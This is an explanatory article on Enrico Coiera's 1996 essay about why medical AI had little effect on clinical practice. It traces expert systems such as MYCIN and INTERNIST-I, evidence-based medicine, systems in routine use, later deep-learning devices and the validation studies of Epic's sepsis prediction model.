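# Enrico Coiera's 1996 essay "Artificial Intelligence in Medicine: The Challenges Ahead"

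## What was artificial intelligence in medicine when Coiera wrote?

*Artificial Intelligence in Medicine: The Challenges Ahead* is a four-page viewpoint essay by Enrico Coiera, then a researcher at Hewlett-Packard's laboratory in Bristol, England. The *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association* published it in November 1996. Coiera argued that 25 years of work on artificial intelligence in medicine had been a remarkable research achievement but had not succeeded, if success means an impact on the practice of medicine. He wrote that much recent work had turned inward and that the field should now look for solutions to problems central to medical practice.

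Artificial intelligence in medicine (AIM) is a research field that began around 1970. In the 1960s, people had tried to make computers diagnose patients using flow charts, Boolean algebra, pattern matching and decision analysis. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine: Where Do We Stand?* that these methods had little or no practical value outside extremely narrow problems. In the early 1970s, researchers began instead to study how experienced clinicians solve problems and to write programs that imitated them. The typical product was the expert system, a program that reasons about a case from knowledge written down by people, usually as if-then rules.

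### How an expert system reached a prescription

MYCIN, the subject of Edward Shortliffe's doctoral work at Stanford University, was an expert system that advised doctors on antibiotics. Doctors often have to start treating a severe infection before the laboratory has identified the organism, so the program had to work out which organisms were likely and which drugs would work against them.

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a run of the program on a real patient, a 34-year-old man with meningitis. His doctors at Stanford did not use MYCIN to treat him. A user typed in that the man had had neurological symptoms for a day, that a stain of his spinal fluid had shown no organisms, and that 99% of the white cells in the fluid were neutrophils, the kind typical of bacterial infection. Several rules about such findings brought the program's confidence that the infection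 was bacterial to 0.98, on a scale where 1 is certainty.

One of the next rules was number 545. Under this rule, if the infection is meningitis, the stain shows no organisms, the infection is bacterial, the patient has no history of neurosurgery, the patient is more than ten days old, and the infection began in hospital, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella* (0.5), *Staphylococcus* (0.3) and *Pseudomonas*. The program had already established the first five conditions. It had no rule to establish the sixth, so it asked the user, who answered yes.

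The figures are certainty factors, an expert's estimates of how strongly a rule's conditions support its conclusion. MYCIN multiplied a rule's certainty factor by the certainty of its least certain condition. Here that gives 0.75 × 0.98, or about 0.74, for *E. coli*. Each further rule supporting the same conclusion raised the figure by part of the remaining distance to 1, and a second rule, based on the patient's blood count, raised *E. coli* to 0.93.

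MYCIN ran these rules backwards, from goal to evidence. Its top-level rule, for choosing a therapy, needed a list of likely organisms. The program therefore looked for rules that concluded something about organisms, then for rules that could establish their conditions, and asked the user a question only when it ran out of rules. This also gave it a simple way to explain its reasoning. When the user typed WHY in reply to the question about hospital infection, the program displayed rule 545 and the conditions already met.

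By the end, four organisms were on the list. The program then prompted for allergies, kidney function and weight, and printed its first-choice treatment: ampicillin, 3.5 grams every four hours, with gentamicin, 119 milligrams every eight hours. The doses were based on the man's weight of 70 kilograms, at 50 milligrams of ampicillin and 1.7 milligrams of gentamicin per kilogram. The program also printed a warning not to mix the two drugs in one bottle.

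### The 1979 test of MYCIN

Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, compared the program with clinicians on this task, choosing drugs for meningitis before anyone knew the cause. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult past cases from a county hospital affiliated with Stanford, including at least one each of bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous meningitis. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each received a written summary of every case. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set of prescriptions.

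Eight specialists from other institutions then graded all the prescriptions. They wrote down what they would have given, then marked each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that a computer had produced some of them.

| Prescriber | Ratings of acceptable or equivalent (of 80) | Cases where most graders approved (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
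|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five specialists averaged 55.5%. MYCIN scored highest, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and the study covered just ten cases. The results suggest that it prescribed about as well as the specialists. The low scores partly reflect disagreement among the graders. In one case, MYCIN and four graders chose penicillin alone. The other four graders wanted a second drug as well and marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

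The blinding matters more than usual here because the typescript credits rule 545 to Yu, the evaluation's first author. The design could test only the choice of drugs. Someone had already collected and written up the findings, and no patient's care depended on the answer. Yu and colleagues left open whether practising physicians would accept the program, how it would affect patients, what it would cost, and what its legal implications would be.

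### The other groups, and INTERNIST-I

Four American centres dominated the field's first decade: Stanford University, the University of Pittsburgh, Rutgers University, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology working with Tufts. They formed a community partly because they shared machines. *The coming of age of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Patel, Shortliffe and colleagues, 2008) describes a computing resource at Stanford, with a sister facility at Rutgers, which researchers elsewhere could reach over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. The US National Institutes of Health paid for the resource. Computer scientists outside medicine also took notice, and in 1978 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted a whole issue to AIM.

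The computer scientist Harry Pople and the physician Jack Myers built INTERNIST-I at Pittsburgh. It was far broader than MYCIN and was meant to diagnose disease across all of internal medicine, including in patients with several diseases at once. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reports that 15 person-years of work had gone into profiles of more than 500 diseases, built from about 3,550 possible findings.

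The program matched patients to these profiles rather than chaining rules. Each finding in a profile had one rating for how strongly it suggested the disease and another for how often people with the disease had it. In the profile for alcoholic hepatitis, spider angiomata, which are small clusters of widened blood vessels in the skin, were rated 2 and 3. The diagnosis gained 10 points if the patient had them and lost 7 if not. It also lost points for important findings that it could not explain. The program then compared the leading diagnosis with its competitors. A disease counted as a competitor if it and the leading diagnosis together explained no more of the findings than one of them did alone. The program accepted the leading diagnosis once it was 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor.

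Miller and colleagues tested INTERNIST-I on 19 published cases from Massachusetts General Hospital, which had 43 major diagnoses in total. The program got 25 right, the hospital's clinicians 28, and the experts who had discussed the cases for publication 35. The program's score somewhat overstates its ability, because the team had reviewed 42 cases and dropped those with a major diagnosis that was missing from the knowledge base. Its most frequent error was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case it attributed a patient's low potassium to a brain disturbance caused by liver disease, but low potassium helps to bring on that disturbance and needed its own explanation. Miller and colleagues concluded that the program was not yet reliable enough for clinical use.

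### What counted as AI in medicine

Two Stanford researchers, Clancey and Shortliffe, collected the main papers of the period in *Readings in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (1984). In a definition that Coiera later quoted in his textbook, they described medical AI as the building of "programs that perform diagnosis and make therapy recommendations". Under this definition, the programs rely on "symbolic models of disease entities" and of how diseases relate to patient factors and clinical signs, which distinguishes them from programs based on purely statistical and probabilistic methods.

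A symbolic model, in this sense, holds statements that a doctor could read and dispute, such as rule 545 or the profile of alcoholic hepatitis. A statistical program calculates the odds of each diagnosis from data on past patients. One such program, for acute abdominal pain, had proved useful in the 1970s, but it was not medical AI by the 1984 definition. A program could use numbers and still count as medical AI. INTERNIST-I used many, but they were shorthand for experts' judgement, because in most cases the medical literature contained no real measurements. This distinction between symbolic and statistical programs described fairly well what most people in the field were doing in 1984, though it would look odd after the later move to machine learning, which derives a model from example data.

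The definition also focused on diagnosis and treatment advice and did not address whether anyone used the programs. Shortliffe and Clancey took up that question in the book's last chapter, *Anticipating the Second Decade*, where they noted that doctors had been hearing about the promise of clinical computing for more than ten years but had yet to see a widely accepted decision support system. They listed seven things that the builders of such a system should show, in order: that doctors need it, that it performs at the level of an expert, that it is usable, that doctors choose to use it, that it changes how they manage patients, that patients are better off, and that it is worth the money. They knew of no system that had passed all seven. Most had been tested only for expert-level performance, as in the study by Yu and colleagues.

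### Two earlier verdicts

Three years later, Schwartz and colleagues raised the matter with a general medical audience in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wrote that a practising physician might well wonder why the revolution had not occurred. William Schwartz himself had predicted in the same journal in 1970 that by 2000 computers would act as a powerful extension of the physician's intellect.

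Their explanation was about the programs' knowledge. Rules interact even when they look independent, so whoever writes them has to foresee how each will affect all the rest, and as a system grows, new rules disrupt old ones in ways that are hard to repair. Internal medicine was too broad to capture like this. Rule-based systems had been used mostly outside medicine, in tasks such as tracing faults on telephone lines, where there is less to cover and a missed fault does much less harm than a missed diagnosis. Programs like INTERNIST-I instead had trouble with diseases that present in an unusual way, change over time, or have signs altered by a second disease or by earlier treatment.

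On this view, both kinds lacked a model of how disease produces its effects in the body. Newer experimental programs reasoned from cause to effect and could explain a diagnosis in those terms, but a full analysis was so slow that they had to reserve this deeper reasoning for hard cases. Schwartz and colleagues still thought it possible that a range of helpful programs would exist by 2000, though probably not much sooner. In the meantime they expected modest uses, such as checking a doctor's plan, which is far easier for a program than producing one.

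Shortliffe, by contrast, thought that for AIM programs to come into effective use, hospitals would need integrated computing environments, in which advice-giving programs work with the systems that hold patient data and retrieve information. That would take money, and leaders who saw medicine as a matter of managing information. The field, he wrote, had reached an age at which "interactions with the outside world are not only natural but mandatory". He gave this assessment as a talk in Maastricht in 1991, when the whole of AI was in one of its "winters", a time of disappointed expectations and scarce money, and published it as *The adolescence of AI in medicine* (1993).

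In *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine: Weighing the Accomplishments, Hype, and Promise* (2019), Shortliffe listed the questions that researchers had been asking one another before the Maastricht talk. One was whether AIM had made a clear contribution to AI, psychology or clinical medicine. He answered yes for AI and psychology, but wrote that an impact on clinical medicine "was still to be achieved". Another was why there were so few studies of systems in routine use. He pointed to the difficulty of the problems, the way such systems can disrupt clinical work, and the lack of standards for connecting them to anything else.

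So Coiera was not the first to conclude that the field had fallen short, and by 1996 that view was hardly controversial among the people who had built it. The issue that printed his essay also carried an editorial titled *AIM: quo vadis?* (1996), or "AIM: where are you going?". The cause was still an open question. Schwartz and colleagues blamed the programs' shallow knowledge, Shortliffe stressed the missing infrastructure around them, and Coiera criticized the problems researchers had chosen to work on.

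### Records and evidence in the mid-1990s

Shortliffe's integrated environment depended on the electronic medical record, a computer record of a patient's history, results and treatment that other software can read. Without an electronic record, the user in the MYCIN consultation had to copy facts from the hospital record into the program so that it could reason about them. This meant answering 43 numbered questions, some laid out as tables because the hospital record grouped those items together.

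A few hospitals had computer systems that gave advice as part of routine record-keeping. HELP, a hospital information system that went into operation in 1980, could issue alerts or suggestions automatically as staff entered data into a patient's record. Most places had nothing comparable. Coiera wrote in the textbook chapter *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2003) that most institutions and practices still did not have all their working data in electronic form.

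Evidence-based medicine was the newer of the two developments; the name had come into use only in the early 1990s. It means basing care on systematically gathered research, above all controlled trials, which compare patients who receive a treatment with similar patients who do not. By contrast, the builders of MYCIN and INTERNIST-I drew on published cases and studies but relied on experts to judge how much each finding should count. Coiera expected medicine's growing emphasis on evidence to provide the right environment for the change he wanted in AIM.

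## What did Coiera say had gone wrong, and was he right?

Coiera's verdict depends on his measure of success. In *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, he asked whether AIM had affected the practice of medicine, which is roughly the fifth of the seven things Shortliffe and Clancey wanted builders to show. AIM had done well by two other measures, the ingenuity of its programs and how well they matched experts.

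Coiera said that much recent work had turned inward, to problems where medicine and AI meet. An example might be how a program should combine several uncertain findings. This interests researchers in both fields, but few doctors on a ward would list it among their difficulties. Coiera had been harsher in *AI in medicine*, a paper for a London colloquium in February 1996, where he wrote that over the previous ten years the field had mostly not contributed directly to mainstream AI or to medicine, and that its work appeared in specialist informatics journals rather than routinely in medical or AI ones.

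His remedy was to turn to problems central to medical practice. In the essay's abstract he predicted only that evidence-based medicine would favour this change, without giving a date or naming a technology.

### Why evidence-based medicine suited computers

Coiera cited a 1992 study in which Antman, Chalmers and colleagues showed how far expert opinion on heart attack treatments could lag behind the evidence. For each treatment, they pooled the trial results again whenever a new trial was published. This gave the earliest date at which a careful reader could have known that the treatment worked. They then compared these dates with what review articles and textbooks had recommended over 30 years.

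Drummond Rennie, the journal editor who had handled the paper, and Iain Chalmers recounted the findings in the James Lind Library's *Systematic reviews of clinical trials* (2009). More than half of the experts did not recommend clot-dissolving drugs, even for particular groups of patients, until 13 years after pooled trials could have shown that the drugs worked. The delay was ten years for routine use of antiplatelet drugs, which help prevent clots. The pooled trials also showed that one class of drugs for irregular heartbeat increased deaths.

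These findings were a problem for expert systems, because builders who relied on experts' judgement also copied experts' delays in recommending effective treatments. A program built in 1980 from the advice of leading heart specialists would probably have left out routine antiplatelet treatment, although trials could have shown its value by 1976. Pooled trial results, by contrast, are already written down, so someone can enter them into a program and update them when a new trial appears.

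Coiera also cited a trial in which computers helped produce the evidence. Morris (1994), in *Randomized Clinical-Trial of Pressure-Controlled Inverse Ratio Ventilation and Extracorporeal CO2 Removal*, reported on 40 patients with severe acute respiratory distress syndrome, in which the lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood. The team randomly assigned 19 patients to ordinary mechanical ventilation and 21 to a new therapy, which began with a different pattern of ventilation and went on to a machine outside the body that removed carbon dioxide from the blood.

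Doctors and nurses could see which treatment a patient was getting, so they might have worked harder on one group than on the other. To prevent this, the team used computerised protocols, treatment plans written precisely enough for a computer to recommend each next step from the patient's data. The computers gave instructions around the clock for managing oxygen levels in both groups. The protocols controlled care 86% of the time, and the two groups got similar attention. Staff changed one of the main ventilator pressures 2.6 times a day in each group, and average blood oxygen was the same.

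After 30 days, 42% of the patients on ordinary ventilation were alive, compared with 33% of those on the new therapy. The difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.8), and Morris recommended against using the new therapy outside controlled trials.

Overall survival was 38%, about four times what the team had expected from historical data. The trial could not measure the protocols' effect, because both groups were treated with them. The comparison with earlier patients also reflects every other change in intensive care and any difference in how ill the patients were. The 86% is more useful here, because it shows that intensive care staff let a computer's instructions govern a large part of the treatment of very sick people, whereas no patient's care had depended on MYCIN's answers in its 1979 evaluation.

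The trial also suggests why evidence-based medicine and computing might suit each other. A treatment that varies with whoever is on duty is hard to test, so researchers have to write down exactly what staff should do and when, and a computer needs equally exact instructions.

Programs could also help with protocols after a trial had begun or finished. EON, developed at Stanford, used data from an electronic medical record to recommend the treatments and laboratory tests that a protocol called for. The paper describing it, *EON* (1996), directly followed Coiera's essay in the journal. Coiera had cited an earlier account by Musen, Tu and colleagues (1995), *A component-based architecture for automation of protocol-directed therapy*.

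EON was designed to adapt a protocol, which describes treatment for patients in general, to one patient whose condition changes. For example, a protocol might call for a lower dose after three weeks of moderate anaemia. The patient's record will contain dated blood counts, but probably no entry for "three weeks of moderate anaemia". One component of EON, called RÉSUMÉ, inferred such descriptions from dated results. Another, Chronus, searched the patient database by time. A planning component then used the protocol's outline to build a specific plan for the patient, and other software let people enter and maintain the protocols.

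The team could reuse this machinery because the medical content was separate from it. They first used EON in T-HELPER, a computer-based patient record that gave advice on people following clinical trial protocols for HIV infection or AIDS, and then quickly built a prototype for breast cancer. These projects tested the engineering but did not show whether patients would do better.

### Why clinicians left the programs unused

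Coiera gave practical reasons in his 2003 textbook chapter, *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, citing his own work from 1994. Some programs could not get the data they needed because there were no electronic records. Others had such poor interfaces that people did not use them even where they would have helped. Much of the early reluctance, he wrote, arose because the programs did not fit naturally into the process of care, so using them took extra effort from busy staff. The 43 numbered questions in the MYCIN consultation illustrate that effort.

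Coiera accepted that some staff disliked or did not understand computers, but said it was perhaps dangerous to blame this for the reluctance to use the programs. He thought people would use a system if they saw a benefit in it, and would probably reject it if they did not, whatever its true value. He also did not mainly blame accuracy, since the programs had repeatedly proved reliable. Here he disagreed with Schwartz and colleagues, who had blamed the programs' shallow knowledge.

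The chapter's account is broader than the essay's diagnosis. Its complaint that some systems solved problems nobody had noticed is close to what Coiera had said in 1996. But it also cites missing records and bad interfaces, which are separate causes of failure. A program aimed at the most pressing problem in the hospital would still fail if it could not get the data. Shortliffe had said much the same in *The adolescence of AI in medicine* when he called for integrated computing environments.

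Some of the best evidence on how much the choice of problem mattered comes from Wyatt (1999), in *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, a commentary on one of the original MYCIN papers. Wyatt found it curious that the MYCIN researchers had chosen diagnosis for a project lasting years, because many patients already have a diagnosis or can get one from a specific test. When one group of researchers gave physicians online access to the medical literature, 41% of the physicians' queries were about choosing therapy and only 6% were about diagnosis.

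Wyatt also drew on a review of 68 randomised trials of clinical decision support systems, software that gives clinicians alerts, interpretations or advice about a particular patient. Clinical practice clearly improved in 33 of 45 trials of advice on therapy or preventive care, and in one of five trials of advice on diagnosis. Five trials are too few to establish a success rate, and most of the 33 successes may not have involved AI, but the gap is large and in the direction Coiera's argument would suggest.

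Wyatt's most telling case is ACORN, a program that advised on patients with chest pain in an emergency department. Patients there faced long delays because the cardiac care unit was short of beds. ACORN was meant to shorten the delays by improving decisions, but it hardly helped, and a more accurate version would have had the same problem. Wyatt advised auditing current decisions before building anything, to find out which errors people are making and why.

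Diagnosis was not always the wrong target. According to Wyatt, a statistical program developed in Leeds to diagnose acute abdominal pain halved the rates of serious errors and unnecessary surgery in 12 hospitals. Doctors do need help diagnosing abdominal pain, because they have to decide quickly whether to operate. But because the program was statistical, it fell outside the 1984 definition of medical AI.

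### The systems that hospitals did use

AIM did have some effect on practice. PUFF, an expert system that interprets breathing tests, went into use at a San Francisco hospital in 1977, almost twenty years before Coiera's essay. Its makers sold a commercial version to hundreds of sites. In *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Coiera reported that PUFF was still in routine use after many thousands of cases.

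The same chapter describes PEIRS, an expert system that wrote interpretations of test results for a hospital's chemical pathology department. It covered thyroid tests, blood gases, glucose tolerance tests and several others, and produced 80 to 100 reports a day, about a fifth of the department's total. Its diagnostic accuracy was about 95%, which implies four or five faulty reports a day. A pathologist checked each report and could correct it before it went to the wards, and checking a draft is less work than writing one.

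HELP, the hospital information system, handled admissions, discharges and orders as well as issuing alerts. Its advice therefore appeared in software that staff already used, so they did not have to open a separate program and enter the patient's details. HELP was about as close as anyone had come to the integrated environment Shortliffe wanted.

| System | Where the data came from | Existing task it supported | How staff received its output |
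|---|---|---|---|
| PUFF | Breathing tests | Interpreting the results | As an interpretation of the test |
| PEIRS | Laboratory tests | Writing pathology reports | As a report that a pathologist checked |
| HELP | The hospital's computer record | Ordering and managing care | As alerts and suggestions within the record system |

In all of these cases the data were already available, because someone had ordered a test or filled in a record for other reasons. The programs did part of a job that staff already had to do. A doctor who received a PEIRS report did not need to know that a computer had drafted it, and kept full responsibility for examining and treating the patient. MYCIN's designers had instead imagined the doctor sitting down to work through a consultation with the program.

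Coiera's chapter lists 19 examples of expert systems that had gone into routine use, seven of them in laboratories. For 15 of the 19, he cites a publication from 1996 or earlier. This suggests that the field had achieved more than the essay's verdict implies, although some of the 15 may not have been in use when he wrote it, since a paper can describe a system before a hospital adopts it. But most of the systems were small and specialised, and many worked out of clinicians' sight. The verdict holds much better for the programs that had made AIM famous, which were meant to advise doctors on difficult cases. Coiera wrote that most of the early diagnostic systems never got beyond the research laboratory.

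Some of the surviving systems came to be used mainly for teaching or reference. DXplain, from Massachusetts General Hospital, takes a patient's findings and ranks possible diagnoses from a database of more than 2,000 diseases. By 2003 a number of hospitals and medical schools used it, but mostly for teaching and as an electronic textbook. INTERNIST-I similarly became a reference system, Quick Medical Reference.

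Meanwhile, much simpler software had produced better evidence of benefit. In a two-year study published in 1984, which Coiera describes in the chapter, researchers randomly assigned the clinicians in a general medical clinic to receive computer reminders or not. Among patients eligible for a flu or pneumonia vaccine, those whose clinicians received reminders had significantly fewer winter hospital admissions and emergency visits. A reminder that a vaccine is due needs no model of disease and would have held little interest for AI researchers, but it addressed forgetfulness, a common problem in practice.

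### Was the knowledge itself the obstacle?

Maojo and Kulikowski (2026), two researchers with long experience of the field, give a different explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Medicine*. They argue that a powerful reason expert systems failed in clinical practice was that experts cannot fully put their knowledge into words. Kulikowski had built one of the first such systems, CASNET, at Rutgers.

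To build an expert system, a knowledge engineer interviewed experts, or had them talk through cases, and turned what they said into a form a computer could use. Maojo and Kulikowski point out that after about ten years in a field, much of an expert's reasoning has become automatic and partly unconscious, so even a willing expert can report only some of it. They recall an experienced physician who sometimes had a "gut feeling" that something was missing from a diagnosis, but could not say what until after a thorough evaluation. Researchers called the general problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

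If this was the main obstacle, Coiera's advice would not have helped much. People building a program for a central clinical problem would have learned just as little from experts, and perhaps less, since central problems tend to be broad.

The bottleneck explains a good deal about why broad programs were hard to build, and it fits the trouble INTERNIST-I had in covering all of internal medicine. It explains less convincingly why doctors did not use the narrower programs. MYCIN's results against the Stanford specialists suggest that its builders had captured enough knowledge for its task. Yet according to Wyatt, no one used it routinely in clinical practice, and its developers archived it in the early 1980s. PUFF and PEIRS were also expert systems, but hospitals used them every day. They differed from MYCIN mainly in the job they did and how they got their data, which supports Coiera.

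Besides the bottleneck, Maojo and Kulikowski say that early programs tended to do worse when moved from the institution that developed them to other institutions, where the data and the doctors' habits were different. They also say that poor clinical integration was already a visible problem in the 1970s. One of their examples, PERFEX, shows how long a sound product could take. This expert system for reading heart scans took two years to design and build, then about five years of evaluation at several centres before it was approved for clinical use. It is also on Coiera's list of systems in routine use.

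Evidence-based medicine offered a way around part of the bottleneck. A clinical guideline already states what doctors ought to do, so nobody has to extract that knowledge from an expert. Wyatt argued that programs that try to reproduce a doctor's actual reasoning, or the body's workings, always seem limited in scope and accuracy. He thought a guideline was easier to model because its writers had already made the simplifying assumptions.

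Turning guidelines into programs is still not easy. Drawing on their work on EON, Tu and Musen wrote in *A Flexible Approach to Guideline Modeling* (1999) that guidelines set goals, choose between alternatives, put actions in order and interpret data, and that they make varying assumptions about time, uncertainty and exceptions. A programmer has to spell out the things that a doctor reading a guideline fills in without much thought.

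By 2003 there was some evidence that guidelines delivered by computer could change practice. In a 1998 randomised trial that Coiera describes in *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, some clinicians saw prescribing guidelines on screen whenever they tried to order the antibiotic vancomycin. Use of the drug fell by 30%, and courses of treatment became shorter. The clinicians saw the advice as they made the decision, in a system they already used, and it applied to a task they performed all the time.

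Evidence about patients' health was much more limited. The chapter summarises a review of 55 evaluations of decision support systems, of which fewer than a quarter were randomised trials. Fifteen of the 55 found improved patterns of care, four found no significant change, and the rest did not measure them. Only six evaluations measured illness, and one of those found an improvement. Three measured deaths, and none found a significant effect.

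## Did better data and integration bring AI into clinical use?

Coiera and Shortliffe had both pointed out that early programs lacked electronic data and ran separately from the systems hospital staff used. US hospitals largely solved the data problem between 2008 and 2018 by adopting electronic records. The share with a basic electronic medical record rose from 9% in 2008 to 44% in 2012 and 98% in 2018, according to *Non-federal Acute Care Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2026) from ONC, the federal office for health information technology. A basic record lets staff document care, place orders and view test results. Much of the push came from the HITECH Act, a 2009 law under which the government paid hospitals to adopt electronic records.

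Electronic data can still be poor. In the mid-1990s, Maojo and Kulikowski tried to use machine learning to extract prediction rules from about a thousand records of patients with rheumatoid arthritis, but they had to discard all but 340 because the rest were faulty. They warn that today's databases of millions of records may hide the same problems, such as transcription errors and treatments that changed over time.

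### Why deep learning needed digital records and images

Most recent medical AI uses deep learning, a form of machine learning based on neural networks, which are layers of simple calculations with adjustable weights. Deep learning depends on data from the start, whereas an expert could write a rule for MYCIN without any patient data.

Suppose a developer wants a network to find broken ribs on X-rays. The network receives each image as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. It combines these numbers using its weights, layer by layer, and produces a probability that a rib is broken. The training software compares this probability with a radiologist's label for the image and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with thousands of other images. The developer therefore needs many labelled digital images, and the labels often come from the reports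 and diagnoses in patients' records. A hospital that keeps its X-rays on film and its notes on paper can't supply the images or the labels.

This approach also avoids much of the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, because a radiologist who cannot explain how they spot a faint fracture can still mark where it is. But nobody can read a trained network as they could read rule 545. The network contains only weights, and Maojo and Kulikowski describe such systems as black boxes.

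They say AI turned from written knowledge to data in the mid-1990s, about when Coiera was writing. Deep learning took off after 2012, when a deep neural network won a prominent image recognition contest by a wide margin. So a statistical method brought AI into hospitals on a large scale, and it was of the general kind that the 1984 definition had distinguished from medical AI.

### What the US regulator has authorised

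The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell medical devices in the United States, keeps a public list of devices that use AI. In *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, Mesko (2026) counted 1,614 in September 2026. The FDA authorised 27 of them from 1995 to 2012 and 335 in 2025. MedTech Dive notes that the list is not exhaustive, and the agency sometimes adds older devices later.

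Radiology accounts for 1,230 of the devices, or 76%, followed by cardiovascular medicine with 154 and neurology with 76. A study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* also found that growth was concentrated in image-rich specialties, with few devices in many of the specialties that do much of the country's clinical work. One would expect this pattern if a shortage of usable data had been holding the field back. It is harder to reconcile with Coiera's hope that researchers would start from the problems central to medical practice.

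Authorised devices are also not necessarily in use. By Mesko's count, 1,553 of the 1,614 went through a route called 510(k), in which a company shows, without new clinical trials, that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Lunde (2026) found evaluations of patient outcomes, such as deaths or readmissions, for only three devices.

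### How far AI sat inside hospital systems

*Automation in Contemporary Clinical Information Systems* (Magrabi, Lyell and Coiera, 2023), a review in the *Yearbook of Medical Informatics*, covered 62 studies from 2021 and 2022 of machine learning in real clinical settings. It excluded work that had only developed or tested a model on historical data. The studies came from 19 countries, and 45 were set in hospitals. The system was meant for diagnosis in 37 studies and for triage in ten. In about two-thirds of the studies, a person had to confirm or approve what the system produced.

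Only 22 of the 62 studies described a connection to existing clinical systems, such as electronic medical records or laboratory software. Some of the other teams may have had a connection and not mentioned it.

One of the connected systems worked much as PEIRS had. It ran in a hospital laboratory and used each patient's age, sex, routine blood count and a marker of inflammation to estimate the risk of low iron stores. Over a month it led to about one new diagnosis of iron deficiency a day. By contrast, a program that gave family doctors advice on antibiotics for urinary infections had no link to their records, so they had to enter each patient's characteristics on a web page. Even with electronic records, a team running a trial in cancer radiotherapy needed a great deal of time to extract the data and review them by hand.

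The review contains little about routine use, because only three of the 62 studies tracked whether clinicians used the system. In one, an emergency department in Argentina had a program for reading chest X-rays, and staff used it for 15% of the X-rays over five months, or about eight times a day.

Another hospital installed software that flagged scans with a suspected blood clot in the lungs so that radiologists could read them sooner. It caught 80% of the clots and correctly cleared 95% of the scans without one. Nine months later, the software had not sped up radiologists' reporting or patients' movement through the department. Decades earlier, ACORN, the chest pain program, had also failed to shorten delays.

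### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells one of the most widely used electronic medical record systems in the United States. In 2018 it released a model to predict sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and can kill quickly if untreated. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model took its data directly from the medical record, updated each patient's score every 15 minutes and could alert staff in software they already used. If data and integration were enough, the model should have performed well.

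*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model at the University of Michigan. An external validation tests a model on patients from outside the places where it was developed. This one covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The study measured the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random patient with sepsis than to a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model's value was 0.63, much worse than Epic had reported.

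The model raised alerts for 18% of patients, according to a Patient Safety Solutions column on the study. It caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value).

In 1,000 hospital stays at these rates, about 70 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag 180 patients, of whom about 23 would have it, so staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find each true case. The model would miss the other 47 patients with sepsis, or 67% of them.

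According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic objected that the Michigan team had set a low alert threshold, which would produce more false alarms. Epic's point about false alarms is fair, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and the area under the curve does not depend on the threshold.

The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, objected in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he considered imprecise, though he did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic had plenty of electronic data, but billing practices vary between hospitals and departments, and a code entered for payment is a poor guide to when a patient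 became ill.

The model also used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert at that point comes too late to help much.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first version used fixed coefficients, whereas hospitals train the second on their own patients, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. At each system, they set each version's threshold so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases, then looked at how many false alarms it produced.

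| Test | Area under the curve | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Patients flagged per true case | Cases missed per hundred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, Michigan, 2021 study | 0.63 | 33% | 12% | about 8 | 67 |
| Version 1, four health systems, 2026 study | 0.65–0.84 | 60% (set by the team) | 7–14% | 7–14 | 40 |
| Version 2, four health systems, 2026 study | 0.82–0.92 | 60% (set by the team) | 13–26% | 4–8 | 40 |

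The new version was better at every site. It typically flagged the cases it caught 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians ordered tests or antibiotics for suspected sepsis, depending on the site. That could be useful, although staff would still have to check four to eight patients for each true case.

The 60% also overstates how many cases the model would catch in practice. The team followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. This removed 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so catching 60% of the rest amounts to about 42% of the total.

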